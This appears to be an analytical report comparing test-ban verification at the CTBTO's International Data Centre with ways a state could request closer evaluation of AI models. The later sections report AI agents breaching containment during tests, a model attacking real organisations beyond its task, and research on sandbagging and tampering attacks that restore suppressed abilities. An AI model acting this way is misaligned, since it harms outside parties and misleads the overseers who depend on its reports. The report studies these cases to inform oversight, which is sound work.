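| Moment-tensor estimation | The source was shallow and pushed outwards | Whether a few weak recordings can separate an explosion from shallow slip |
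| P/S ratio | The tremor resembles explosions more than earthquakes | Whether the explosive was chemical or nuclear |
| Isotope ratios | The gas is a few days old | Whether it came from a plant or a bomb |
| Atmospheric transport modelling | Air from the plant and the mine reached the station | Which of them released the gas |
| Matching | The tremor and the gas are compatible | Whether this is a coincidence |

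Some of these doubts matter less when the methods agree. Together, a source at the mine, a high P/S ratio and a pattern of many small charges would be much stronger evidence of a routine blast than any one of them alone. But even when the seismic methods agree, analysts cannot tell from them whether a single explosion was nuclear.

Muffled, or "decoupled", tests are especially difficult to analyze because there are few recordings to compare them with, and the P/S ratios of ordinary explosions may not be a reliable guide. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a recent US experiment in Nevada as an imitation of such a test in a tunnel. The experiment gives analysts one known event to compare with new signals, although the rock at Lop Nor may behave differently.

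## Does the service work in practice yet?

The service works only in part. The IDC has analysts and prototype software for studying a single event closely, but in October 2026 the secretariat was still defining its procedures for handling a request. No government appears to have announced a formal request for a special study or an expert technical analysis. The closest known case is the search for a missing Argentine submarine in 2017, when IDC staff did similar work without such procedures.

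### Ten years of development

The signatories put procedures for expert technical analysis on the Preparatory Commission's list of tasks in 1996. Nineteen years later, in *Expert Technical Analysis procedures at the International Data Center, CTBTO*, IDC scientist Rozhkov (2015) still called the service "a complex and not well defined area". Rozhkov explained that it involved data, products, methods and software that were not always directly connected, and that the IDC should work on all of them in parallel to have a tested and approved service before the treaty took effect. Rozhkov's contribution covered methods, such as locating an event by comparing it with earlier ones.

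By 2021 some of these methods had become prototypes. Kitov and colleagues presented the Spot Check Tool and ParMT as parts of an "Expert Technical Analysis Suite". The name blurred the legal distinction between expert technical analysis and special studies, because ParMT estimates an event's depth and magnitude, and the purpose of a special study under paragraph 19 is to improve such values. A government that wanted only a better depth estimate might reasonably have wondered which service to request. Its choice could also affect what it paid, since only special studies are unconditionally free.

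The secretariat separated the two services more clearly in 2025. When it announced a February webinar, CTBTO described them as distinct and promised updates on operating procedures and flow charts for both. In September, Tipka and Prior wrote that staff had produced procedures and use cases "over several years", but they presented the results as "our current understanding" rather than settled rules.

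### The draft concept of October 2025

A month later, the secretariat presented a draft "Minimum Viable Concept" in Vienna to experts from national data centres and research institutes. The term resembles the software industry's "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that people can use. According to CTBTO, earlier meetings had gathered the signatories' expectations, and this one was meant to "stress-test" the concept and find out whether experts considered it understandable, useful and feasible.

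The secretariat does not appear to have published the draft itself, but its announcement of the meeting lists five parts:

| Part of the draft | What it covers | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The difference between a special study and expert technical analysis | Which service handles a borderline request? |
| Requests | A structured process, with criteria for ranking requests | Which requests come first, and who decides? |
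| Methods | An agreed list for both services, with procedures for adding and maintaining methods | Who has to agree to a new method? |
| Operating procedures | How staff carry out the work, with templates and other documents | When may analysts depart from the procedures? |
| Reports | The possible contents of the three output reports | How should a report express doubt? |

The order of requests will matter as soon as two governments ask at once. Suppose the small country in the invented case asks about its week-old tremor on the same day that another state asks about an event from 2018. The first request should probably go first, because the physical traces that inspectors would look for are disappearing, while the 2018 recordings will be just as good next month. Ranking by urgency is fairly easy to defend, but ranking by importance would be much harder, since staff would have to decide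 whose suspicion was more serious and the treaty gives all States Parties an equal right of verification. Taking requests in the order they arrive would be simplest and hard to call biased, but it could leave an urgent request waiting behind a very long one.

Experts could present a method at the October meeting if its purpose was to update the standard values, use additional data from a state, or help identify an event's source. How a method would then get onto the agreed list is not public. One possible test would be to try it on past events whose causes are known, but there are very few such cases for some kinds of event.

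If the IDC used only methods from a list that experts from many countries had agreed in advance, an accused state could not easily claim that the analysts had picked a method to get the answer they wanted. The requesting state would also know roughly what it would receive. But the events most in need of special analysis are often unusual, and an existing method may not suit them.

Participants could also submit a paper on what their state expected from special analysis and how it would probably use it. This request suggests that the secretariat was still unsure what governments wanted from the service 29 years after they wrote it into the Protocol.

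### What has happened since

The secretariat hoped the meeting would refine the concept, produce clear action points and win wider endorsement among experts. The secretariat does not appear to have published any results, so it is unclear whether the experts endorsed the concept or asked for large changes.

The most recent public information comes from the announcement of a webinar on 20 October 2026. In it, CTBTO still described the purpose of its technical meetings as "defining" the operating procedures and gathering methods for the two services. It used nearly the same sentence for the February 2025 webinar, except that staff were then "developing" the methods. The 2026 announcement did not mention the Minimum Viable Concept by name. The secretariat may have dropped the concept or moved on to the detailed procedures, which were part of it.

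CTBTO (2026) scheduled the webinar for two hours and invited experts to send in questions instead of presentations. The agenda listed the choice of methods under preparations for the next in-person meeting, in October 2027, so the list of methods is unlikely to be final before then.

The software is unfinished too. In its annual report for 2025, CTBTO wrote that staff were still improving the IDC's ability to estimate moment tensors. New software for radioactive gases is meant to support "any future" requirements for expert technical analysis, which implies that nobody has fully settled those requirements.

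Progress is probably slow in part because nothing forces the secretariat to finish. The treaty has no date for entry into force, and the experts' next in-person meeting comes two years after their last. It is reasonable for the IDC to put the routine bulletins first, since they serve every signatory every day. But the secretariat also tells current signatories that the IDC must respond to their requests, and a government that takes this seriously could send one now.

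### The operational manual is still a draft

The IDC's operational manual would contain the rules that all the member states have approved. *IDC System Specification Document* (Harris and Lober, 2014), a technical report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists a "Draft Operational Manual" among the documents behind a planned redesign of the IDC's software. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2017* (2018) also refers to draft manuals. There is no public sign of a final version, and the states cannot formally adopt one until the treaty is in force.

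The draft nevertheless has practical force. Harris and Lober, for example, required the new software to measure data availability as the manual specifies. Signatories could give the rules for special analysis similar force by adding them to the draft now. If the secretariat keeps the rules only in its own operating procedures, it can presumably change them more easily. That would help while the service is new, but a small state would have less protection if the secretariat refused its request.

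The IDC as a whole is also still in provisional operation. Its plan for becoming fully operational has seven phases, and the first four cover design and planning. The test plan for the sixth phase was already in preparation in 2017. Experts held two meetings in 2025 to finalise revision 6.0 of the test plan and discussed it again in April 2026, according to CTBTO's *Technical Meeting on the IDC Validation and Acceptance Test Plan* (2026).

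Provisional operation can also delay requests. In 2017 the IDC aimed to issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin within 10 days, compared with the two days that will apply after entry into force. A state that waited for the reviewed entry before requesting a special study could therefore wait more than a week before the experts started.

### Has any state made a formal request?

No request for expert technical analysis has become public. There may still have been some, because the results would go to other states and not to the press, and a government might prefer to ask quietly. But the secretariat's material on the service discusses use cases, expectations and future requirements, and never mentions a completed request. If the IDC had handled several, staff would probably have mentioned what they learned, even if they didn't name the states. It seems likely that there have been few or none.

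The dispute over the signals of 22 June 2020 would have been an obvious occasion for a state to request expert analysis. According to CTBTO, both of Floyd's public statements in February 2026 were replies to questions from the media, but any signatory could have asked for more. JIIA puts the coordinates that Floyd published well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nor test site, so a government might have wanted a special study to calculate the margins of error and establish whether the site lay within them. Neither the secretariat nor any government has said that such a request was made.

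### The search for the San Juan

The ARA San Juan, an Argentine Navy submarine with 44 people on board, left Ushuaia on 8 November 2017 for its home port of Mar del Plata. It last made contact on the morning of 15 November, from the South Atlantic. More than a dozen ships and aircraft joined the search.

Majalla's profile *Rafael Grossi* credits Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, with the idea of using the test-ban network and with persuading Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's executive secretary, to have the hydroacoustic records reviewed. The profile was published after Grossi had become head of the International Atomic Energy Agency and may exaggerate his part, but other evidence also places him at the centre of the contacts between Vienna and Buenos Aires. None of the public accounts by CTBTO staff mentions a formal request under the Protocol.

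The staff began searching on 20 November. Nielsen, Zampolli and colleagues describe the search in *CTBTO's Data and Analysis Pertaining to the Search for the Missing Argentine*. The automatic system had produced no event, because its designers had tuned it to find nuclear explosions and reject most other sounds. So the analysts went through several days of recordings from two hydrophone stations, one at Ascension Island and one at the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean. A sound reaches each hydrophone in a group of three at a slightly different time, which lets analysts work out the direction it came from. They kept only the signals that came from the direction of the submarine's route.

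They found a short, sharp signal at both stations, which were about 6,000 and 7,700 kilometres from the submarine's last known position. The directions from which the signal reached the two stations crossed close to that position, and the sound had started at 13:51 GMT, 3 hours and 21 minutes after the last contact. The IDC's lead analysts then checked the finding with the centre's standard tools.

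Grossi passed the result to Argentina's foreign minister on the morning of 23 November, according to the Argentine broadcaster El Trece. A navy spokesman announced it and said it matched information received from the United States the day before. On 24 November, CTBTO (2017) published the time and coordinates on its website and explained that the work had taken so long because staff had sorted through thousands of possible signals and in some cases developed new algorithms.

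Argentina then helped to test the result. On 1 December its navy dropped a depth charge, equivalent to about 100 kilograms of TNT, from an aircraft at a known position in the same area. The two stations recorded the explosion, and the analysts placed it 39 kilometres from the announced position. This was good evidence that the stations could locate a fairly small underwater explosion from thousands of kilometres away.

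The analysts also used a seismic station at Tornquist, Argentina, which is not part of the IMS. With the hydrophones alone, the area with a 90 per cent probability of containing the source was nearly 1,000 kilometres long and 44 kilometres wide, covering about 33,700 square kilometres. Adding data from this station reduced the area to 748 square kilometres but hardly changed the best estimate of the location.

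Searchers found the submarine's wreck a year later, about 900 metres down and less than 20 kilometres from the estimated location. Going by the published figures, it lay inside the large area but a few kilometres outside the small one, so a search confined to the small area would have missed it. This is not a serious failure, since a 90 per cent area should miss one time in ten and the sound may not have come from directly above where the wreck settled.

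Mario Zampolli, a CTBTO engineer, said in Scientific American's *How an Underwater Sensor Network Is Tracking Argentina's Lost Submarine* that the sound was not natural and had some features of an explosion, but that it was "really very difficult" to call it one. The team later compared the signal in detail with that of the depth charge. Both contained an echo a fraction of a second after the main sound. In the depth charge's signal, this echo was consistent with a pulsating gas bubble. Even so, in *CTBTO's contribution to the search of the missing Argentine submarine*, Nielsen, Zampolli and colleagues reached no definitive conclusion about the source.

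### How this differs from a request under paragraph 20(c)

Argentina could not have relied on paragraph 20(c), because the treaty was not in force. Both Argentina and CTBTO treated the work as a civil and scientific application. CTBTO illustrated it in the section of its annual report on such uses, which include tsunami warnings, and Argentina (2021) described it that way when thanking the organisation at a conference on the treaty.

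In technical terms, the case falls between the two services. The main result was a location, which a special study might improve. But only an expert technical analysis could have used the Tornquist recordings, and only if Argentina had supplied them, whereas the analysts seem to have identified the station themselves. The depth charge was much closer to what the Protocol provides for, because Argentina created a reference event for the analysts and told them where it was.

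The CTBTO also handled the result differently, publishing the findings in its own name for anyone to read instead of leaving Argentina to own the result and sharing it only with other states. The event also has an entry in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, according to *Hydroacoustic Observations from Recent Small Underwater Events in the South Atlantic Ocean* (2019), so other signatories could find it among the routine products.

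Publishing was easy because Argentina was asking about its own submarine and accusing nobody. The staff had good reason to release what they knew quickly, and no government had an obvious reason to object. In the dispute over Lop Nor, by contrast, 11 days passed between the CTBTO's first statement and its disclosure of the two small events. The San Juan case is good evidence that the IDC can do the technical work, but weak evidence of how it would behave if one state asked about another's suspected nuclear test.

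Argentina had a location only about three days after the search of the recordings began, within the 96 hours that the Executive Council will have for deciding on an on-site inspection. A full explanation of the cause would have taken much longer, and none was ever produced in this case.

The analysts could work this fast partly because they were free to improvise. Zampolli described writing software for the purpose and discussing the signals with colleagues. Under a strict version of the agreed method list, they would have had to use a listed method or wait for approval of a new one, and the experts' next in-person meeting might have been two years away. It would be better to let analysts use an unlisted method in urgent cases, provided they identify it in the report and give other states enough detail to repeat the calculation.

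## Can anyone already demand a closer evaluation of an AI model?

The European Commission can demand a closer evaluation under powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. Elsewhere, governments have mostly tested advanced models with the developer's consent. No arrangement in force appears to let one state have an international body test another state's declared model. A declared model is one that a state or developer has reported to such a body under an agreement.

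Suppose the small country's electricity company finds intruders in its network. The attack looks like the work of an AI agent, most likely a model that a foreign developer released a month ago after routine safety tests. The government wants to know whether the model could have done it, but has no staff who can find out. It needs a closer evaluation, which goes beyond the routine tests and is done at a state's request.

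| Arrangement | Who can start a test? | Can the developer refuse? | Who does the work? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Only by risking a fine | Commission staff or independent experts | The Commission, and the developer if it faces a fine |
| UK and US government institutes | The institute, usually by agreement with the developer | Yes, unless the model is public | Institute staff | The institute, the developer and sometimes the public |
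| Joint exercises by several institutes | The participating institutes | Not if the model is public | Their staff | The public, at least in part |
| White House accord | The company | The commitment is voluntary | Auditors the company hires | Unclear |
| Paris Call | Unclear | The commitment is voluntary | Outside testers | Unclear |

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these developers, describes technical dialogues with them as a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogues are not enough.

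Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, one formal power is to require a developer to hand over the documentation it must keep and any other information needed to assess its compliance.

*Article 92*, also from the European Commission's edition, lets the AI Office test the model itself. The Office may do this if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU. It has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need its consent. In the invented case, evidence that the model could break into grids across Europe would probably justify an evaluation, but a break-in at one electricity company might not.

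The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted 13 days before the powers took effect, lets the testers ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. The testers may get as much access as the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the work.

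The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise, the developer could see which dangerous skills the testers were looking for and adjust the model before the next round.

This is far more than the IDC's analysts can demand, because the Commission can go straight to the party that holds the evidence.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. A developer might prefer to leave that market, but its departure would almost certainly attract attention.

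### Testers who can also punish

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The implementing regulation requires it to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether the objection is good enough.

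The check on contracts is sensible but may be awkward, because many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models learned by working with the companies that make them. The IDC has a similar difficulty with seismologists who know a particular region.

The test-ban treaty separates technical analysis from judgement, but under the AI Act the same institution evaluates the model, decides whether the developer has broken the law and sets the fine. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there seems to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage. A government that suggested an evaluation might therefore start a case that it could not direct or stop.

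The results would also be shared less widely than an expert technical analysis, which every State Party may read. Article 92 does not provide for a report to the member states. If the Commission is considering a fine, the developer can see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, except for other parties' business secrets, and has at least 21 days to respond. The Protocol does not give these rights to a state suspected of a nuclear test.

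### Can a member state ask for an evaluation?

A national authority can ask the European Commission to evaluate an AI model, which is the nearest thing in EU law to a state's right to request analysis from the International Data Centre. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 88*, the authorities that supervise AI products in each country "may request the Commission to exercise the powers laid down in this Section", which include evaluation under Article 92. The request must be "necessary and proportionate" to help the authority with its own tasks under the Act.

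If the small country belonged to the EU, its authority could therefore write to the Commission about the suspected model. But the clause is weaker than the IDC's duty under paragraph 20(c). It does not oblige the Commission to act, nor does it set a deadline for a reply or entitle the authority to the results. The authority would also have to connect the request to its own supervisory work, so a general worry about a foreign model might not be enough.

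The Act's scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission, can also raise concerns about a model. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but again it doesn't have to.

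The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Experts who only suspect a problem could then seek documents that would confirm or dispel the suspicion before deciding whether to issue an alert.

Springlex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* also lets national authorities ask the panel for help with their own supervision. For a member state with few AI specialists, this is quite similar to the IDC's service, except that the experts give advice and only the Commission can force a developer to give access to its model.

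None of this would help if the small country were outside the EU. Its government could still send evidence to Brussels and hope that the Commission or the panel took an interest.

### What the Commission has done so far

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left these powers largely unchanged. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission's edition of the Act dated 27 July 2026 marks no amendments to Articles 91 and 92.

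The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to several developers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that they covered copyright as well as safety and security (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

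Two incidents became public a few weeks before those first requests. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

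The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to explain every case in which a model had breached containment, and say whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed. It does not mention a qualified alert, so the panel seems to have had some influence without using its strongest power.

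No OpenAI or Anthropic model has been evaluated under Article 92. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a Commission spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act would allow even those proceedings, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's evaluation power may be weakest before release, when a test could do the most to prevent harm. An international agreement would have to specify whether a state could ask about a model that its developer was still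 testing.

The Future Society and other groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, want the Commission to move faster. In a letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they urge EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also argue that the EU relies too heavily on what developers declare about themselves and should build up its capacity to check.

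To prepare, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it also sought experts for a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of the most capable models. But as with expert technical analysis, the legal basis is in place and there is no publicly known case of its use, four months after the powers took effect.

### Testing by agreement

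The UK and US governments have more experience of testing models, but they have relied mainly on developers' cooperation. When the UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator and could not declare a system safe. The IDC's role is limited in a fairly similar way.

Evaluators can get good access when a developer cooperates. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK institute, includes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. But a developer can offer less access next time, particularly if the last results were embarrassing.

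The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The small country is not a party to such agreements. It could ask the UK or US government for help, but either could decline, and a government that had just invested heavily in the developer might not seem neutral.

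Consent matters much less when a developer publishes a model's weights. In 2025 CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it could download and run them without DeepSeek's permission. The US Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead. A third country might reasonably have wanted a second opinion from someone with less stake in the results, and it could have run its own tests if it had enough expertise.

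Ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint tests, including one in ten languages on models whose weights were already public. These tests were mainly meant to improve shared methods. They show that testers from several countries can examine the same model together, which any international service would require. But they don't give a worried member the right to choose the next model.

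### Promises of outside testing

Two sets of promises from the autumn of 2026 bring in outsiders without giving states a right to call on them. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily committed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. The commitments are between the companies and the US government, so the small country has no standing to order an audit. An auditor might check whether a company follows its own safety rules without testing whether its model can break into an electricity grid.

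The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, has a more international membership. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's report that month, it promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines. That wording leaves open who decides when testing is appropriate, and a developer could say that its model had already had enough.

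The signatories also promised to share alerts about serious incidents. This promise may be more useful to the small country than the promise of testing, because an alert about a similar break-in elsewhere would give it a reason to suspect the model.

Outsiders sometimes examine a model's behaviour after something goes wrong. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published an inquiry into how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, so it depended on OpenAI for access to internal evidence. A similar inquiry into the attack on the electricity company would need the developer's agreement, and the developer might well refuse if it expected to be sued.

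### Proposals for international verification

Much of the published work on verifying AI agreements is about whether states are keeping to limits on AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. Its members would check compliance largely by tracking AI chips and their use. That could help a state that suspected a rival of secret training, but the small country's complaint is about a model that everyone knows exists and whose training may have been lawful.

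*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, comes closer. One of its examples is a rule that developers may deploy powerful models widely only after somebody has evaluated the risks and judged them manageable. A state might use the proposed methods, which include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, to confirm that the evaluation took place and that the developer released the same model it had tested. The state would need another arrangement to get a new test after the attack on its electricity company.

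Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and an open letter summarised by Uuk calls for the EU to support it. Uuk's summary does not specify whether a state could ask the board to test a particular model. The EU is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Virkkunen has pointed out that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders.

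Article 88(2) of the AI Act therefore has the clearest existing wording for a request. An international version would have to replace the national authority with a state and the Commission with a common body, and it would have to require that body to answer requests, which the Commission can ignore. Access would be harder to secure. The Commission can threaten a developer with the loss of a large market, whereas an international body would probably have to rely on the developer's home government to make the developer cooperate.

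## What would a right to request closer evaluation of an AI model require?

Such a right would mainly require access to the model. When a state asks about a tremor, the IDC already has the recordings, because the countries that host monitoring stations must send them to Vienna. An AI model usually runs on computers that its developer controls, and the developer can change the model, withdraw it or deny outsiders access to it.

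AI evaluators would have one advantage over seismologists, who cannot repeat the tremor of 2 March. Evaluators with the right model could experiment by having it attempt the same break-in 1,000 times.

An international body could do this for the small country's electricity company only if several arrangements were in place before the attack:

| Requirement | Nearest equivalent at the IDC | What could go wrong without it |
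|---|---|---|
| A declaration that fixes the exact version | An event's entry in the bulletin | Evaluators test a different model from the one in the attack |
| Preserved weights and test records | The archive of recordings | There is nothing left to test |
| A duty to grant access | The duty to send IMS data | The developer refuses |
| Secure computing | Authenticated data and restricted accounts | The model leaks, or the test harms outsiders |
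| Common routine tests | The standard products | Nobody knows what an unusual result looks like |

### Fixing and keeping the exact version

A product name does not identify a model precisely enough. The developer can change the weights under the same name, and the model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its tools and the filters around it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to the test configuration unless it explains how the testers drew them out. A declaration should therefore list the settings as well as the weights.

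The developer could identify the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so the international body could hold the hash while the developer kept the model.

A matching hash would show that the evaluators had the declared file, but not that customers were using the same one. Evaluators can look for a mismatch by sending questions to the service customers use. The method in *KBF* (2026) uses questions about numerical facts that a particular model can only just recall, since other models tend to get different ones right. In a trial, it caught all 155 substitutions and never rejected a genuine model. Of 28 real services that resold access to AI models, seven did not match the model they were supposed to offer.

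A reseller trying to save money is easier to catch than a developer trying to mislead inspectors. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds no software method that works reliably against a determined provider. It favours trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can certify which code and weights are running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the problem as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but says existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states.

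The developer would also have to keep old versions of the model, which could matter as much as old recordings did in the Novaya Zemlya case. Storage is cheap because a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes. Someone would also have to preserve the software needed to run the model and protect the copy from theft.

Test records should include every attempt, with the prompts, settings and scoring rules. If a developer reports two successful break-ins but not the number of attempts, nobody can check the success rate. The small country can tell whether a 4 per cent success rate is unusual only if every declared model undergoes the same routine tests.

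### A duty to let the evaluators in

A treaty binds states, so the developer's home state would need a law requiring the company to cooperate. The law would also have to set a deadline, because a developer could otherwise agree to everything requested and deliver it a year later.

The evaluators also need enough time with the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, testers can usually find only obvious problems and cannot design a new test or rerun a failed one.

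None of this is necessary for a model with published weights.

### What different kinds of access can reveal

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask questions, set tasks and read the answers | Abilities that training has suppressed or that the model hides |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further and test it again | Why the model behaves as it does |
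| Weights | Read and alter the model's internal workings | Things that nobody yet knows how to recognise |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that queries alone were not enough, and later experiments support this for suppressed abilities. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues used several methods to make a small open model "unlearn" hazardous biology. The model originally answered 70 per cent of a set of questions on the subject correctly, and the most successful method cut that score to 26 per cent. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it to only 28 per cent, but the best attack that altered the model itself raised it to 66 per cent.

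An evaluator who could only ask questions would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Whether that would be a serious mistake depends on who is using the model. Someone who has stolen the weights can fine-tune them, so 66 per cent is the relevant figure. For ordinary customers, who can only type prompts, 28 per cent may be more relevant.

Fine-tuning also helps when a model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models and secretly trained two of them to do badly on certain tests. A second team spent 160 person-hours working with transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and classified only one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

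Fine-tuning on a single correct answer nevertheless worked well for finding out what a model could do. It brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models on the tasks where they had been holding back, although the detectives ran out of time to use it on one of them during the game. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. That would hardly matter to the small country, which wants to know what the model can do, not whether it was hiding its ability.

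Access to the weights is not always an advantage. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent searched other models for habits, such as flattery, that researchers had planted in them. The agent's most successful tools only queried the models. Tools that read the models' internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models and made almost no difference on another.

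A sensible rule would start with queries, allow fine-tuning whenever the question is about what a model can do, and give access to the weights only if evaluators can explain why they need them. Developers can offer fine-tuning through an interface, so the weights need not leave their servers.

### Narrowing an estimate

The AI counterpart of a special study would make a routine result more precise. Suppose an agreement requires a declared model to succeed in no more than 10 per cent of its attempts to break into a standard simulated network. In the routine test, the model succeeds in 2 of 50 attempts, or 4 per cent. With so few attempts, a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent could easily score 4 per cent by chance.

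The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of successes, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If evaluators calculated such intervals for many tests, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Successes | Attempts | 95 per cent interval | Is the rate below 10 per cent? |
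|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.1 to 13.5 per cent | Unclear |
| 4 | 100 | 1.6 to 9.8 per cent | Yes, narrowly |
| 40 | 1,000 | 3.0 to 5.4 per cent | Yes |
| 80 | 1,000 | 6.5 to 9.8 per cent | Yes, narrowly |

The number of attempts needed depends on how close the model is to the limit. At a measured rate of 4 per cent, 100 attempts are just enough to bring the interval below 10 per cent, but at 8 per cent it takes about 1,000. The evaluators should fix the number in advance, because if they kept going until the interval fell below 10 per cent, they would pass too many models by luck.

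The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 1,000 attempts consist of 20 tries at each of 50 networks, success may depend mostly on the network. The interval of 3.0 to 5.4 per cent would then be too narrow for estimating the success rate on new networks.

Even a precise result below the limit may be less reassuring than it looks. An attacker who can try 50 times, with a 4 per cent chance each time, has an 87 per cent chance of getting in at least once. The states would have to fix this problem themselves by changing the limit.

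### Investigating a cause

The counterpart of expert technical analysis would start from something unexplained that the requesting state supplies. The electricity company might hand over its network logs, the intruders' files and a plan of the network. Evaluators could then proceed as follows:

1. They build a sealed copy of the network.
2. They run the suspected model and other leading models against it many times.
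3. They compare the traces that each model leaves with those in the real logs.
4. They repeat the runs with the model's safeguards removed, in case the attackers had bypassed them.

Suppose the intruders used an unusual sequence of commands. The suspected model produces it in 30 of 100 runs, and two other models each produce it in 10. If the three models were equally likely culprits before the test and there were no other candidates, the probability that the suspected model was responsible would rise from 33 to 60 per cent. That would help an investigator but would not convince a court. A human attacker might also have used the sequence, so the evaluators should state which possible culprits they left out.

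The developer's usage records could be much more conclusive than the simulation. If they show that someone used a customer's account to ask the model about that company's equipment on the night of the attack, the simulation would add little. But if the attackers were running a stolen copy, the developer would have no records of its use.

One such investigation has already taken place. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for that rate is about 11 to 35 per cent, so the behaviour was not rare in these tests.

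*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. An international service could do the same kind of work, although UK AISI had designed the original test and so knew far more about the circumstances than a state usually would.

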